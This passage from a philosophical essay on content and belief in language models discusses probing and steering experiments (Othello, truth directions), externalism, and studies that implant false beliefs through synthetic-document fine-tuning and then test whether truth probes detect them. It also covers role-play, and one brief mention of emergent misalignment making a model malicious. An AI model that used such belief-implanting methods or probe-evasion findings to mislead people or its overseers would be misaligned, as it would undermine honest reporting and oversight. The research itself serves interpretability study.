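The best-known intervention of this kind used Othello, a game in which players trap lines of each other's discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million random legal games, written as lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, down from 93% before training. Memorizing games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

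A small neural network used as a probe could classify each square as black, white or empty, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. But *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes how such a probe could succeed even if the model had no representation of the board. The activations might contain only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules of Othello and used them to compute the board.

To rule this out, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite color. They then let the model continue and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions matched the edited board, even when no legal game could have produced it.

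Linear probes had done badly on this model, with error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The model has a single direction for "belongs to the player whose turn it is", but not for "black". A linear probe that sorted squares into "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% for "black", "white" and "empty".

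Nanda and colleagues could then edit the board by adding a direction to the activations. They counted errors as legal moves the model missed plus illegal moves it predicted, judged by the edited board. Flipping a disc this way reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

These results satisfy Harding's use condition about as well as any experiment has. Flipping one disc changes which moves are legal on other squares, so the test covers the edit's consequences as well as the edited square. However, the model does not rely on its representation of the board alone. Late in a game, it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe can read the whole board, so it probably uses shortcuts too.

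### Pushing statements towards "true"

Marks and Tegmark applied the same idea to the truth of statements. To find which activations mattered, they saved the model's activations for "The city of Toronto is in Canada", then ran the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and swapped in the saved activations one at a time. Several swaps made the model more likely to answer "TRUE", including those at the statement's last word and full stop, where the activations could summarize the whole statement.

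They then pushed the activations there along directions fitted to other datasets, while the model labelled Spanish translations as "TRUE" or "FALSE". Let D be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". The effect of pushing false statements towards "true" is

(D after the push − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

If D is −0.4 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the push raises the false ones to 0.45, the effect is 0.85. An effect of 1 means the model labels the pushed statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true statements. They measured pushes from true to false the same way.

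| Data used to fit the direction | Method | 13-billion model, false to true | 13-billion model, true to false | 70-billion model, false to true | 70-billion model, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
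| Cities, with negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Both kinds of number comparison | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Both kinds of number comparison | Mean difference | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Changing activations along a direction fitted to statements about cities can almost reverse a model's true/false labels for statements about Spanish vocabulary. This is strong evidence that the model uses the information that direction carries, at least when its task is to label statements. The result is also relevant to misrepresentation, because changing an activation can make the model label a false statement as true.

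The bottom row makes it less clear that the direction encodes truth. A direction fitted to likely and unlikely text that contained no true or false statements had an effect of 0.70 in the smaller model. True translations are usually also the likely ones, so this test can't separate truth from likelihood. Negated translations would be a better test.

An accurate probe isn't always effective for intervening on activations. Training on "smaller than" statements as well as "larger than" ones made probes more accurate on the translations, but in the 13-billion-parameter model it cut the mean difference's effect on false statements from 0.71 to 0.26. Logistic regression and the mean difference classified the translations about equally well, but interventions using them had very different effects.

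Kenneth Li and several of his collaborators on the Othello study had already steered a language model towards truthful answers in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). They too found that the mean difference can steer better than a trained probe's direction. Marks and Tegmark's test was stricter in one respect, because they fitted each direction to one kind of statement and applied it to another.

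### The best probe and the best push

A small example shows how a probe can classify statements well but give a poor direction for changing activations. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, x and y, and both are on average 1 higher for true statements than for false ones. The mean difference is then Δμ = (1, 1). Within each group, x and y are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 0.25, so the covariance matrix is Σ = diag(4, 0.25).

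A probe should give x little weight, because x varies so much for reasons unrelated to truth. The best weights are those of Fisher's linear discriminant, which divides each difference by its variance here:

Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1/4, 1/0.25) = (0.25, 4)

This direction and Δμ are about 41 degrees apart, since the cosine of the angle between them is 4.25 / (1.414 × 4.008) = 0.75. The formula (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where I is the identity matrix, gives the directions in between, and a larger λ brings the direction closer to Δμ. The table assumes that x and y are normally distributed and that the model's output responds only to the part of a push along Δμ.

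| λ | Direction | Angle to Δμ | AUROC as a probe | Effect of a push, relative to Δμ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (discriminant) | (0.25, 4) | 41° | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 2.125 | (0.16, 0.42) | 24° | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Very large (mean difference) | (1, 1) | 0° | 0.75 | 1 |

This may explain Marks and Tegmark's results. They scaled each push to change the probe's output from that of an average false statement to that of an average true one. For the discriminant, this push is about (0.07, 1.06), so it would hardly change x, though later layers may depend on x. Marks and Tegmark also prove that, under idealized conditions, logistic regression finds the discriminant.

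Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a family of such directions for two concepts in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families. They fitted the directions for truthfulness to true and false answers from TruthfulQA, and those for sentiment to positive and negative Yelp reviews. They had fewer examples than an activation has numbers, so Σ had no inverse and they always used a λ above 0. This means the small-λ end of their family is not exactly Fisher's discriminant.

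A harder push changes more of everything, so a fair comparison has to hold the side effects constant. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much each push changed the model's next-word predictions after 200 unrelated sentences, and compared all directions at the same average change:

K = average of Σ p₀ ln(p₀/p₁)

Here, Σ is a sum over all possible next tokens, and p₀ and p₁ are a token's probabilities without and with the push. Fixing K only approximates Harding's demand that an intervention leave other properties alone, because a push with little effect on unrelated sentences may still disrupt the task itself.

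In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probes had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98. Their λ was close to the average variance within each group, which Sadeghi and Becker call τ. The AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest when λ was between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ increased the true answer's lead over the best false one by only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did.

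Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probing directions. They counted a direction as "best" if they couldn't distinguish it from the top one with their data. In four of the 59 cases, the ranges for steering and probing overlapped. The exception was truthfulness at an early LLaMA layer, where the mean difference didn't steer towards true answers.

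Exactly where steering works best is less certain. For sentiment, steering along an intermediate direction had 27% to 56% more effect than steering along the mean difference. When the probe and the steering experiment used matching texts, this advantage shrank in Qwen and disappeared in the other two models. The truthfulness results come from a single dataset, although the test questions were new. They also measure changes in the answers' probabilities, which may not change the answer a model gives.

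A further experiment shows why steering studies need a comparison with random directions. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "I don't know" on trivia questions. The models then declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where their wrong answers had varied, but only 2 to 5 points more often where they had repeated the same wrong answer. Steering in a random direction with the same side effect also made them decline 1 to 9 points more often on the questions with varying answers, so any disturbance can change uncertain answers fairly easily.

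### Which of them is the truth direction?

A probe's weights are used to read an activation, whereas the mean difference is a change one can make to it. Plotting both as arrows in the same space hides this difference. Suppose we halve x and double y throughout the model, and adjust the later weights so that its output stays the same. The variances are now both 1, and the mean difference and the discriminant are both (0.5, 2). The 41-degree angle between them is gone, although the model behaves exactly as before.

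The mean difference is still the same push, because adding (0.5, 2) in the new units equals adding (1, 1) in the old ones, but the discriminant is now a different push. The push given by a probe's weights therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of units, and there was never much reason to expect it to be the best one.

The difference between probing and steering also matters when researchers compare models. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit a mapping between the activations of different models, with one rule for transferring probes and another for transferring steering vectors. Probes kept 81% to 91% of their advantage over chance in the new model. The mean difference kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of 12 comparisons. Whether two models "share a truth direction" may therefore depend on whether the phrase refers to probing or steering.

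A third candidate direction, r, is closest to what Harding means by use. It lists how strongly the output responds to a small change in each number of the activation. A small push v changes the output by about r·v, so a small push at right angles to r has almost no effect on the output. Neither the discriminant nor the mean difference has to equal r. And r can vary with the task, so the direction that affects how the model labels a statement may differ from the one that affects how it answers a question.

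So these results don't identify any single direction as "the" truth direction. The model may use the information a probe reads even if the probe's direction steers badly, and a direction that steers well may still be a poor choice for a lie detector.

### Duplicates respond alike

Interventions provide much more evidence than readings do, but all of it is about the inside of the model. Let F be the computation the later layers carry out, so that adding a vector δ to the activation h gives the output F(h + δ). Internal duplicates have the same h and the same F, so every intervention has the same result in both. Even a complete record of every possible intervention therefore could not show whether the duplicates differ in content because of their surroundings.

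For example, suppose one Othello club uses the usual notation, in which letters stand for columns and numbers for rows, and another club does the reverse. Switching between the notations amounts to flipping the board over its diagonal, which leaves the starting position and the rules unchanged, so every list of moves that is legal in one club is legal in the other. If two models are trained in the same way on identical lists, one model on each club's games, they will be duplicates. Their state for E6 is about the fifth column and sixth row in the first club's model, and the sixth column and fifth row in the second's. An experimenter who changes this state to flip the disc gets the same predicted moves from both models.

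Interventions can still rule out some contents. "Mine" switches between the black and white pieces each time the turn changes, while "black" always refers to the same color, and experiments on the model's activations favored "mine". Interventions can't distinguish contents that would lead to the same behavior under every intervention.

Harding's test for misrepresentation seems to avoid this limit, because it can give different results for duplicates. In the earlier example, "arthritis can occur in the thigh" is false in community A and true in community B. A researcher in A would correct the model by shifting its activations for this statement towards "false", which would improve its answers there but make them worse in B. So the model misrepresents arthritis in A but not in B, as an externalist would expect.

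However, the difference comes entirely from the labels and the task, which the researchers supplied. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* objects on similar grounds to explaining representation by mutual information, the quantity behind Harding's first condition. A system that misrepresents must be wrong by its own standards, and the amount of information in a state doesn't provide a standard. A language model that repeats a popular error may be predicting text well. Harding deliberately avoids this problem by stipulating the task, and leaves open whether a model's states are about the world.

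### Swapping what commands mean

One experiment comes closer to testing content because it changes meanings instead of activations. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a 350-million-parameter model on half a million short programs for a robot on a grid. The five commands move the robot forwards, turn it left or right, and pick up or put down a marker. Five pairs of grids preceded each program, showing the robot's world before and after the program ran, but the text never showed the states in between.

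The trained model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids. Jin and Rinard then trained probes to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle after each command. These probes worked to some extent, but the objection to the Othello probes applied to them too. The activations might contain only the starting grids and a list of commands, and the probe might compute the robot's position from those.

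To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the commands new meanings, worked out the states the same programs would then produce, and trained new probes to read those states from the original activations. If the activations contained only a list, a new probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones. Each score is a percentage that combines a probe's accuracy on all three features.

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five commands reassigned |
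|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Small neural network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Larger neural network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings. The right-hand column is hard to interpret because four of the five reassigned commands turn the robot, compared with two originally, so its direction may be harder to track. Swapping left and right is a fairer test, and it lowered the linear probe's score by 5.9 points but the larger network's by only 1.7. A powerful probe can evidently work out much of the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations.

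The experiment rules out the hypothesis that the activations only record the commands and fit any meanings assigned to them equally well. It also counts against the two sets of new meanings, under which the same commands have different effects on the same grids. It does not rule out an interpretation that reinterprets the commands and the grids together.

If we read every grid in mirror image, so that a robot facing east counts as facing west and "turn right" means turn left, every program still takes each starting grid to the correct final grid. A probe for the mirrored states only has to swap its east and west outputs and reverse the sideways distances, so it would also score exactly 63.2. Putnam's relabelling of cities would pass the same test.

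Jin and Rinard's experiment also doesn't show whether the robot is a real machine or a pattern on a screen, because the model's text would be the same either way. And because they didn't change any activations, they have only indirect evidence that the model uses the information the probes detect. That evidence is that the probes' scores rose along with the share of correct programs in the second half of training.

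### Can wide content explain what a model does?

If duplicates respond alike to every intervention, one might doubt that wide content makes any difference to what a model does. Jerry Fodor raised this doubt about people in 1987. He imagined calling every particle in the universe an "H-particle" when his coin lies heads up and a "T-particle" when it lies tails up. Turning the coin over changes every particle from one kind to the other but doesn't change what any particle can cause. Fodor thought the difference between Oscar's thoughts and his counterpart's was similarly irrelevant to explaining what the two of them do.

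Oscar drinks H2O and his counterpart drinks XYZ, so one could object that the two men do different things. Fodor replied that a fair comparison puts them in the same place, and on Twin Earth Oscar would drink XYZ too. One could make the same comparison with language models by copying the Twin Earth model onto a computer on Earth. Given the same prompt and settings, it would produce the same output as the Earth model.

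Fodor concluded that psychology needs narrow content, but he later changed his mind, partly because duplicates with different wide contents hardly ever occur. They hardly ever occur among language models either. Copies of a model are common, but they share a training history. The argument for narrow content requires duplicates that arose from different histories, and nobody has found such a pair.

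Fred Dretske offered a different answer in 1988 by distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. Pressing a doorbell triggers the ring. The electrician's work years earlier is the structuring cause, and it explains why pressing the button rings a bell instead of turning on a light. Dretske thought that the content of a belief belongs in explanations that cite structuring causes. During learning, an internal state comes to control some movement because it indicates something useful, such as the presence of food. What the state indicated during learning helps explain why it now produces that movement.

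Interventions on activations identify triggering causes. Suppose a model labels a statement "FALSE", and pushing its activation along some direction changes the answer to "TRUE". The activation's original position along that direction helps explain why the model answered "FALSE". But it doesn't explain why later layers turn that position into "FALSE", which depends on the training history, including whatever the direction tracked when training shaped those layers. So even if Fodor is right that wide content adds nothing to the trigger, wide content may still help explain how the model came to work as it does.

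XYZ would have produced the same weights, so H2O seems irrelevant to the structuring cause as well. H2O still belongs in the history of a model trained on Earth, just as Anna's foot belongs in the history of a footprint she left, even though her identical twin would have left the same print. Mentioning Anna helps to explain who was there, but not the print's shape. Similarly, to explain why the model predicts that people drink water, it's enough that its training texts were about a clear liquid that people drink.

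An overseer needs different experiments to study the two kinds of cause. Suppose that removing one direction from a hiring model's activations stops the model from rejecting women. The overseer can now change this model's decisions without knowing whether the direction represents gender, first names or career breaks. To stop the next model from developing the same habit, the overseer would need to know which of these the training had rewarded. The overseer could find out by changing the training data, for instance by removing first names, and training the model again.

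## Invented facts and assumed roles

In ordinary training text, reliable authors make most of the true statements, so a truth direction could track either truth or what reliable authors say. Researchers can separate the two by writing some of the training text themselves. They can also have a model speak as someone with outdated beliefs, so that its statements differ from the facts. Since 2025, several groups have used one of these methods and then applied truth probes.

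### Cakes at 450 degrees

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, training a separate copy of the model on each. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the real figure is about 350°F). For each claim, another language model expanded a short description of a world in which the claim was true, a few paragraphs long, into 40,000 documents, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. Slocum and colleagues added 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama to predict all of this text, much as in pretraining. For comparison, they also tried a persuasive prompt and AlphaEdit, a method that overwrites individual associations in a model's weights.

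To find out whether a model was only repeating the claim, the researchers gave it tasks where the claim mattered indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the claim. In one test, they told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer according to what it actually believed. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns.

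The prompt and the documents both changed the answers to indirect questions, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. Under pressure, prompted models often dropped the claim. Models trained on documents usually kept it, and often tried to win their opponent over. Letting a fine-tuned Qwen model reason for longer made almost no difference. How well a claim took hold depended on how plausible the model had found it beforehand:

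| Kind of claim | Example | Under pressure | Strict probe, described below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually holds | Misses all of them |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually holds | Misses three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually holds | Detects them |
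| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gives way | Detects them |

The gravity claim was the clearest example of a brittle belief. The model used an inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find the errors in a text that stated this law, it identified the law as false.

Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each document explaining that its purpose was to make language models believe something false. This made surprisingly little difference, weakening only the egregious claims. Pretence had a much bigger effect. They trained a model on chats with instructions to pretend that the claim was true. When they then removed the instructions, the model answered as if it had never learned the claim.

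### What the probes read afterwards

Slocum and colleagues fitted a standard truth probe to general-knowledge questions and applied it to pairs of answers about each claim. They counted a success only if the probe labelled the implanted answer true and the correct answer false. Training on documents achieved this for most claims outside the egregious group, and so did the prompt, even though prompted models gave up their claims under pressure. This probe therefore can't distinguish claims a model will defend from claims it is only going along with.

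In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction that could expose the implanted claims. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 topics the model had learned about in the normal way. They then trained a probe to label statements on these topics as actually true or false. On topics left out of its training, the probe labeled most of the implanted falsehoods as false but missed the most plausible ones, as the table shows.

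The probe relied partly on signs of hypothetical scenarios and on how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than web pages do, so the probe may also have been detecting their style. The fact that it caught some falsehoods therefore doesn't show that the model secretly disbelieved them.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for disbelief more directly. They used the Jacobian lens, which converts an activation from a middle layer into the words it makes more likely. They counted words such as "false" and "wrong" in the lens's output while versions of Qwen3-8B produced answers. For a model fine-tuned on documents about one false claim, they found few of these words for that claim but many for other false claims.

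They also trained models to accept whatever claim appears in a special tag in the prompt. After training on 10,000 claims, such a model acted on new false claims in 86% of simple questions without citing the tag, compared with 9% for the original model. With the lens, they found hardly any sign of disbelief in a model of this kind either. A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, also acted on the tagged claims but usually cited the prompt as its source.

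Theories that take content from training oddly imply that a state in these models may not be mistaken when it marks a tagged falsehood as true. Training rewarded the models' states for matching the tag, whether or not the claim in it was true, so the state may be doing exactly what training selected it to do.

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) provide a neat comparison between truth and training text. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of 12,358 documents about people who use chatbots. The sets describe the same tasks and settings but differ on whether most users want to help others, exploit them, advance their own interests or simply finish the task. Kumar and colleagues fitted a truth direction to the original model, using statements about cities and Spanish words and the negations of those statements, and applied it unchanged to the four new models.

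Each model's activations lay further towards "true" for the claims in its own documents than for the rival claims, and this result held when the claims were in negated form. The four accounts contradict one another, so at most one can be right. They are also about the same real people, at least if words keep their ordinary reference. The direction therefore followed what each model had trained on, regardless of the facts about users. At least three of the models are mistaken if the direction represents truth, but perhaps none is if it represents what the training text asserts.

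### Playing Darwin

A model playing a role can assert falsehoods without any invented documents. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied 15 characters, ten of them historical figures and the rest typical people of some period. For each character they collected 120 false claims that people of the time would have believed. One of Darwin's was that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They added 120 other false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. A probe should separate the two groups if it detects what the speaker would say, but not if it detects truth.

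The models took on the characters easily. With only a prompt, Llama 3.3 70B gave its name, birthplace and so on in character every time. Sturgeon and colleagues then compared several kinds of fine-tuning, using a scale on which the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1:

| Fine-tuning of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Defends them when challenged | Reasons from them |
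|---|---|---|---|
| On answers given in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training teaches a model to prefer answers that fit a written description of a character's outlook, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. Emergent misalignment happens when fine-tuning on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model malicious in general. The bottom row uses different false claims, and its shift is measured on claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible.

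Ordinary character training thus changed the model's statements much more than its probe readings. After training, the average probe reading was 0.43 for the period's false beliefs and 0.86 for claims that are true now and that the character would also have accepted. To test whether the model would stand by a claim, the researchers inserted the claim as the model's own statement and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model defended 65% of the claims that were true in both periods, 14% of the period's false beliefs and under 1% of the claims that the character would have rejected. It often backed down while staying in character.

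The probes' scores partly reflected what the character believed. Before scaling, they were higher for the period's beliefs than for the rejected claims under every method. On the scale from 0 to 1, with a probe refitted to each model, this advantage was 0.20 for Open Character Training but absent for ordinary character training.

Some theories hold that the content of a model's states comes from the history of words or from training. On these theories, a prompt can't change what most of the states are about, because it doesn't change that history or the training. The model's state for "species" is about species whether it speaks as Darwin or as an assistant. "Aether" is a harder case because aether doesn't exist, but the word's history goes back to the same failed theory in either role. Shallow role-play seems instead to change the model's attitude toward a claim, so that it produces the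 claim without treating it as true.

Open Character Training also changes the weights, which adds to the history that matters on a selection theory. Training rewarded the states that helped produce what the character would say. The shift of 0.12 could be the beginning of a false belief or a better record of the character's opinions.

### Directions that turn around in conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found much larger changes without any fine-tuning. They fitted a direction in Gemma 3 27B using yes-or-no questions about basic facts, with no earlier conversation. Then they told the model that it was opposite day and gave it examples of reversed answers. After this, the wrong answers to new questions lay on the "factual" side.

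This flip isn't obviously an error. If two speakers agree to say the opposite of what they mean, "No" communicates yes, so a direction that tracks what an answer communicates should flip under that agreement.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the direction with opposite-day examples included and labelled by the facts. They tested it on longer conversations, in one of which the model discusses its own consciousness. In another it praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. They measured how well the direction separated right answers from wrong ones by

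margin = Σ [φ(right answer) − φ(wrong answer)]

where φ is an answer's score along the direction and the sum runs over the questions. If right answers score 2 and wrong ones −1, each question adds 3 to the margin, and if they swap places, each subtracts 3. For general questions the margin stayed positive, but for questions on the topic of the conversation it became negative. The model's own answers changed in the same way. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general ones.

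The flip also occurred when the researchers replayed a conversation that another model had produced. In a scripted exchange where two copies of a language model debated whether they were conscious, the direction flipped each time the speaker changed.

An externalist should check whether the questions keep the same meaning throughout a conversation. "Do you experience qualia?" is about felt experience, but whose experience depends on whom "you" refers to. At the start that is presumably Gemma, and later it might be a character, in which case a new answer would not be a new belief about the same thing. But a change in whom "you" refers to can't explain the debate, because the speakers are copies of one model and the correct answer should be the same for both. There the direction seems to follow what the current speaker claims. Lampinen and colleagues also think role-play explains their results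 better than a change of belief does.

The results don't quite fit the earlier example of Ada and Ben, in which a network that detects one error stops expecting correct statements in the rest of the text. In Gemma, the direction kept sorting general facts correctly after a long run of nonsense about chakras. The direction must be sensitive to something narrower, such as what a particular speaker says about a particular topic.

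### A false belief or a true story?

The model trained on the documents about cakes may falsely believe that real cakes bake at 450°F, or it may correctly represent that cakes bake at 450°F in the fictional world of the documents.

We can't use a truth probe to decide between the two descriptions, because we should expect it to read "true" on either one. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B and found that those trained on empirical facts also worked well on facts within fiction, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor".

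For ordinary words, theories based on the history of use favor the interpretation that the model has a false belief. Llama learned "cake" from many people who used the word for cakes, and the model that wrote the synthetic documents had learned it from people too. A false claim doesn't change what its words refer to, so a hoax about Paris is still about Paris.

Invented names are different, because they can fail to refer to anyone. One of Slocum and colleagues' false claims is that traders unconsciously favor prices that fit the Fibonacci sequence, and the documents credit this discovery to a Dr. Elena Marconi. The chain of uses behind her name goes back to a language model that made her up. The same document can thus give a model both a false belief about financial markets and an empty name. In a separate test, replacing invented people and institutions with real ones did not change how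 well models adopted the claims, so whether a name refers doesn't seem to affect how models learn from text that contains it.

The familiarity of a fictional name affects how models answer questions about real facts. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) put 100 statements about things that don't exist into a prompt and then asked models about real facts. Some of the statements came from known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and others used new names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The new names generally disrupted the answers more, and models often no longer labeled as true over half of the true statements they had labeled that way before. Neither Bikini Bottom nor Norminsk is a real city, so a difference in reference can't explain why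 their effects differed.

The answer is less definite on selection theories. Pretraining may have selected Llama's states about baking because they recorded what reliable authors write, and by that standard 450°F is wrong. Fine-tuning then selected changes to those states that helped predict the invented documents, and 450°F is accurate to those documents. If only recent selection counts, there is a stronger case that Llama correctly represents a fiction.

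### Brains in vats

The choice between false belief and accurate fiction resembles an old problem about deception. In *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam imagines that all thinking creatures are brains in a vat and always have been. A computer gives them experiences of a normal world. The machinery came into existence by chance, so nobody designed it with real trees in mind. Because nothing connects these brains to real trees, Putnam concludes that their word "tree" refers to something else, perhaps to images of trees or to the features of the program that cause those images. When such a brain thinks that there is a tree ahead, it is right as long as the program is in the corresponding state. (If it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it is wrong, because its word "vat" doesn't refer to real vats either.)

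Chalmers developed this idea in an essay on the film *The Matrix*. On his view, a brain that has spent its whole life in a vat has mostly true beliefs about trees and tables, though those trees and tables are ultimately made of computation. But if someone was connected to the computer only yesterday, their word "tree" still refers to ordinary trees, so their belief that there is a tree ahead is false. Smith is in much the same position on his first day on Twin Earth.

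Slocum and colleagues' models resemble the newly connected brain. The invented documents total about 20 million tokens (40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each), while Meta pretrained Llama 3.3 on about 15 trillion, or 750,000 times as many. "Cake", "oven" and "degree" already referred to things long before the models were trained on the invented documents, so the implanted claim is a false claim about cakes. Smith's words changed their reference after some years on Twin Earth, and perhaps enough invented text could have a similar effect, but no theory specifies how many tokens it would take.

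A model trained only on invented text could be more like the lifelong brain in a vat. Suppose a program simulates an imaginary continent, keeps records of its towns and writes millions of pages about them in a made-up language. A model trained only on these pages would have no states about our towns, and so no false beliefs about them. If it represents Vell as north of Ora, and the program's records also place it there, then by Chalmers's reasoning the model is right about the simulated towns.

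What lies behind the invented text matters too, not just its share. If someone wrote an entire archive of lies in English, "Paris" would still refer to Paris, because the writer used it for that city. A model trained on nothing but the lies could therefore be wrong about Paris. Putnam ruled out this kind of link by having the vat arise by chance. Chalmers's reply also depends on an organized process behind the experiences, which the beliefs can be true of. The program that simulates the continent provides such a process, but a collection of unrelated stories doesn't, so a model trained on those stories would have little to be right about except the text.

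### Telling the readings apart

Some observations would favor one description of a fine-tuned model over the other:

| Observation | If the model has a false belief about our world | If it represents a fiction correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A truth probe reads "true" | Expected | Expected |
| No internal signs of disbelief | Expected | Expected while the model keeps to the fiction |
| The model uses the claim in practical tasks without any cue | Expected | Not expected |
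| It keeps the claim when asked to set aside false training | Expected | Not expected |
| It treats people and companies from the documents as real | Expected | Not expected |

On the tests of practical use and resistance to pressure, the models trained on documents mostly behaved as if they had false beliefs about our world. The model trained to pretend, by contrast, didn't carry the claim over into ordinary use. The gravity model as a whole doesn't fit either description.

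The test in the bottom row needs a control. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents about AI models with odd habits, such as promoting themselves. When asked whether the things invented for the documents were real, the model gave a probability of 95%, up from 25% before the training. But it also gave 53% for the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, and 55% for Harry Potter, up from 3% and 1%.

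If a model has partly lost the distinction between fact and fiction, we learn little about a particular thing when the model calls it real. The truth probes showed damage too. The gap between their scores for real and made-up things shrank from 30 percentage points to 10, mainly because the scores for real things fell. Nutter and colleagues avoided much of the damage by training on the documents before post-training and then adding the resulting change in weights to the finished model. This version still accepted the invented things from the documents at a rate of 98%, but it distinguished other fictions from reality much better.

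Fiction about real things might offer a sharper test. When Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the Sun, its factuality direction hardly moved. Yet in Ying and colleagues' study, probes classified the statement about Frodo as true. Frodo exists only in fiction, while Gemma has learned plenty about the real Sun. Perhaps models check claims about real things against what they have learned, even after a story. If so, a "true" reading for the claim about cakes is some evidence against the fiction explanation, but the same reading for a claim about Dr. Marconi is not. This is speculative because the studies used different models, and a story about a conscious language model did move Gemma's direction somewhat.

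A researcher could also train a probe to distinguish facts from claims that are true only in fiction, then apply it to the implanted claims. The training set would need claims from stories set in real places, such as "Sherlock Holmes lived in London", so that the probe couldn't succeed just by recognizing invented names.

None of these tests would detect a model that kept up a pretence in every situation. They also couldn't show whether a belief about our world is true. In a world where Indonesia really did withdraw its application, training on the same text would produce a duplicate model that defended the claim just as firmly, and the claim would be true.

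## When a state with content counts as a belief

Suppose an AI agent has run software tests, and one of its internal states represents those tests as having passed. The agent may believe that they passed, or it may only be supposing so or going along with what a user told it. Belief requires more than content, and philosophers disagree about what else it requires. Representationalists look for an internal state that functions as a belief, while interpretationists ask whether attributing beliefs to the system makes sense of its behavior.

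### Four standards for an internal state

Herrmann and Levinstein ask whether a language model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks in generating text. They propose four standards for such a mark, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They set aside questions of reference, so showing that a state meets all four standards would not settle what it is about.

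Accuracy means that the readings should mostly be right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. "Paris is in France" is a suitable test sentence, but "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" is not, because experts disagree about it. The standard matters because true beliefs should help explain why the model succeeds. Accuracy isn't enough by itself, as the probes that failed on negated sentences showed.

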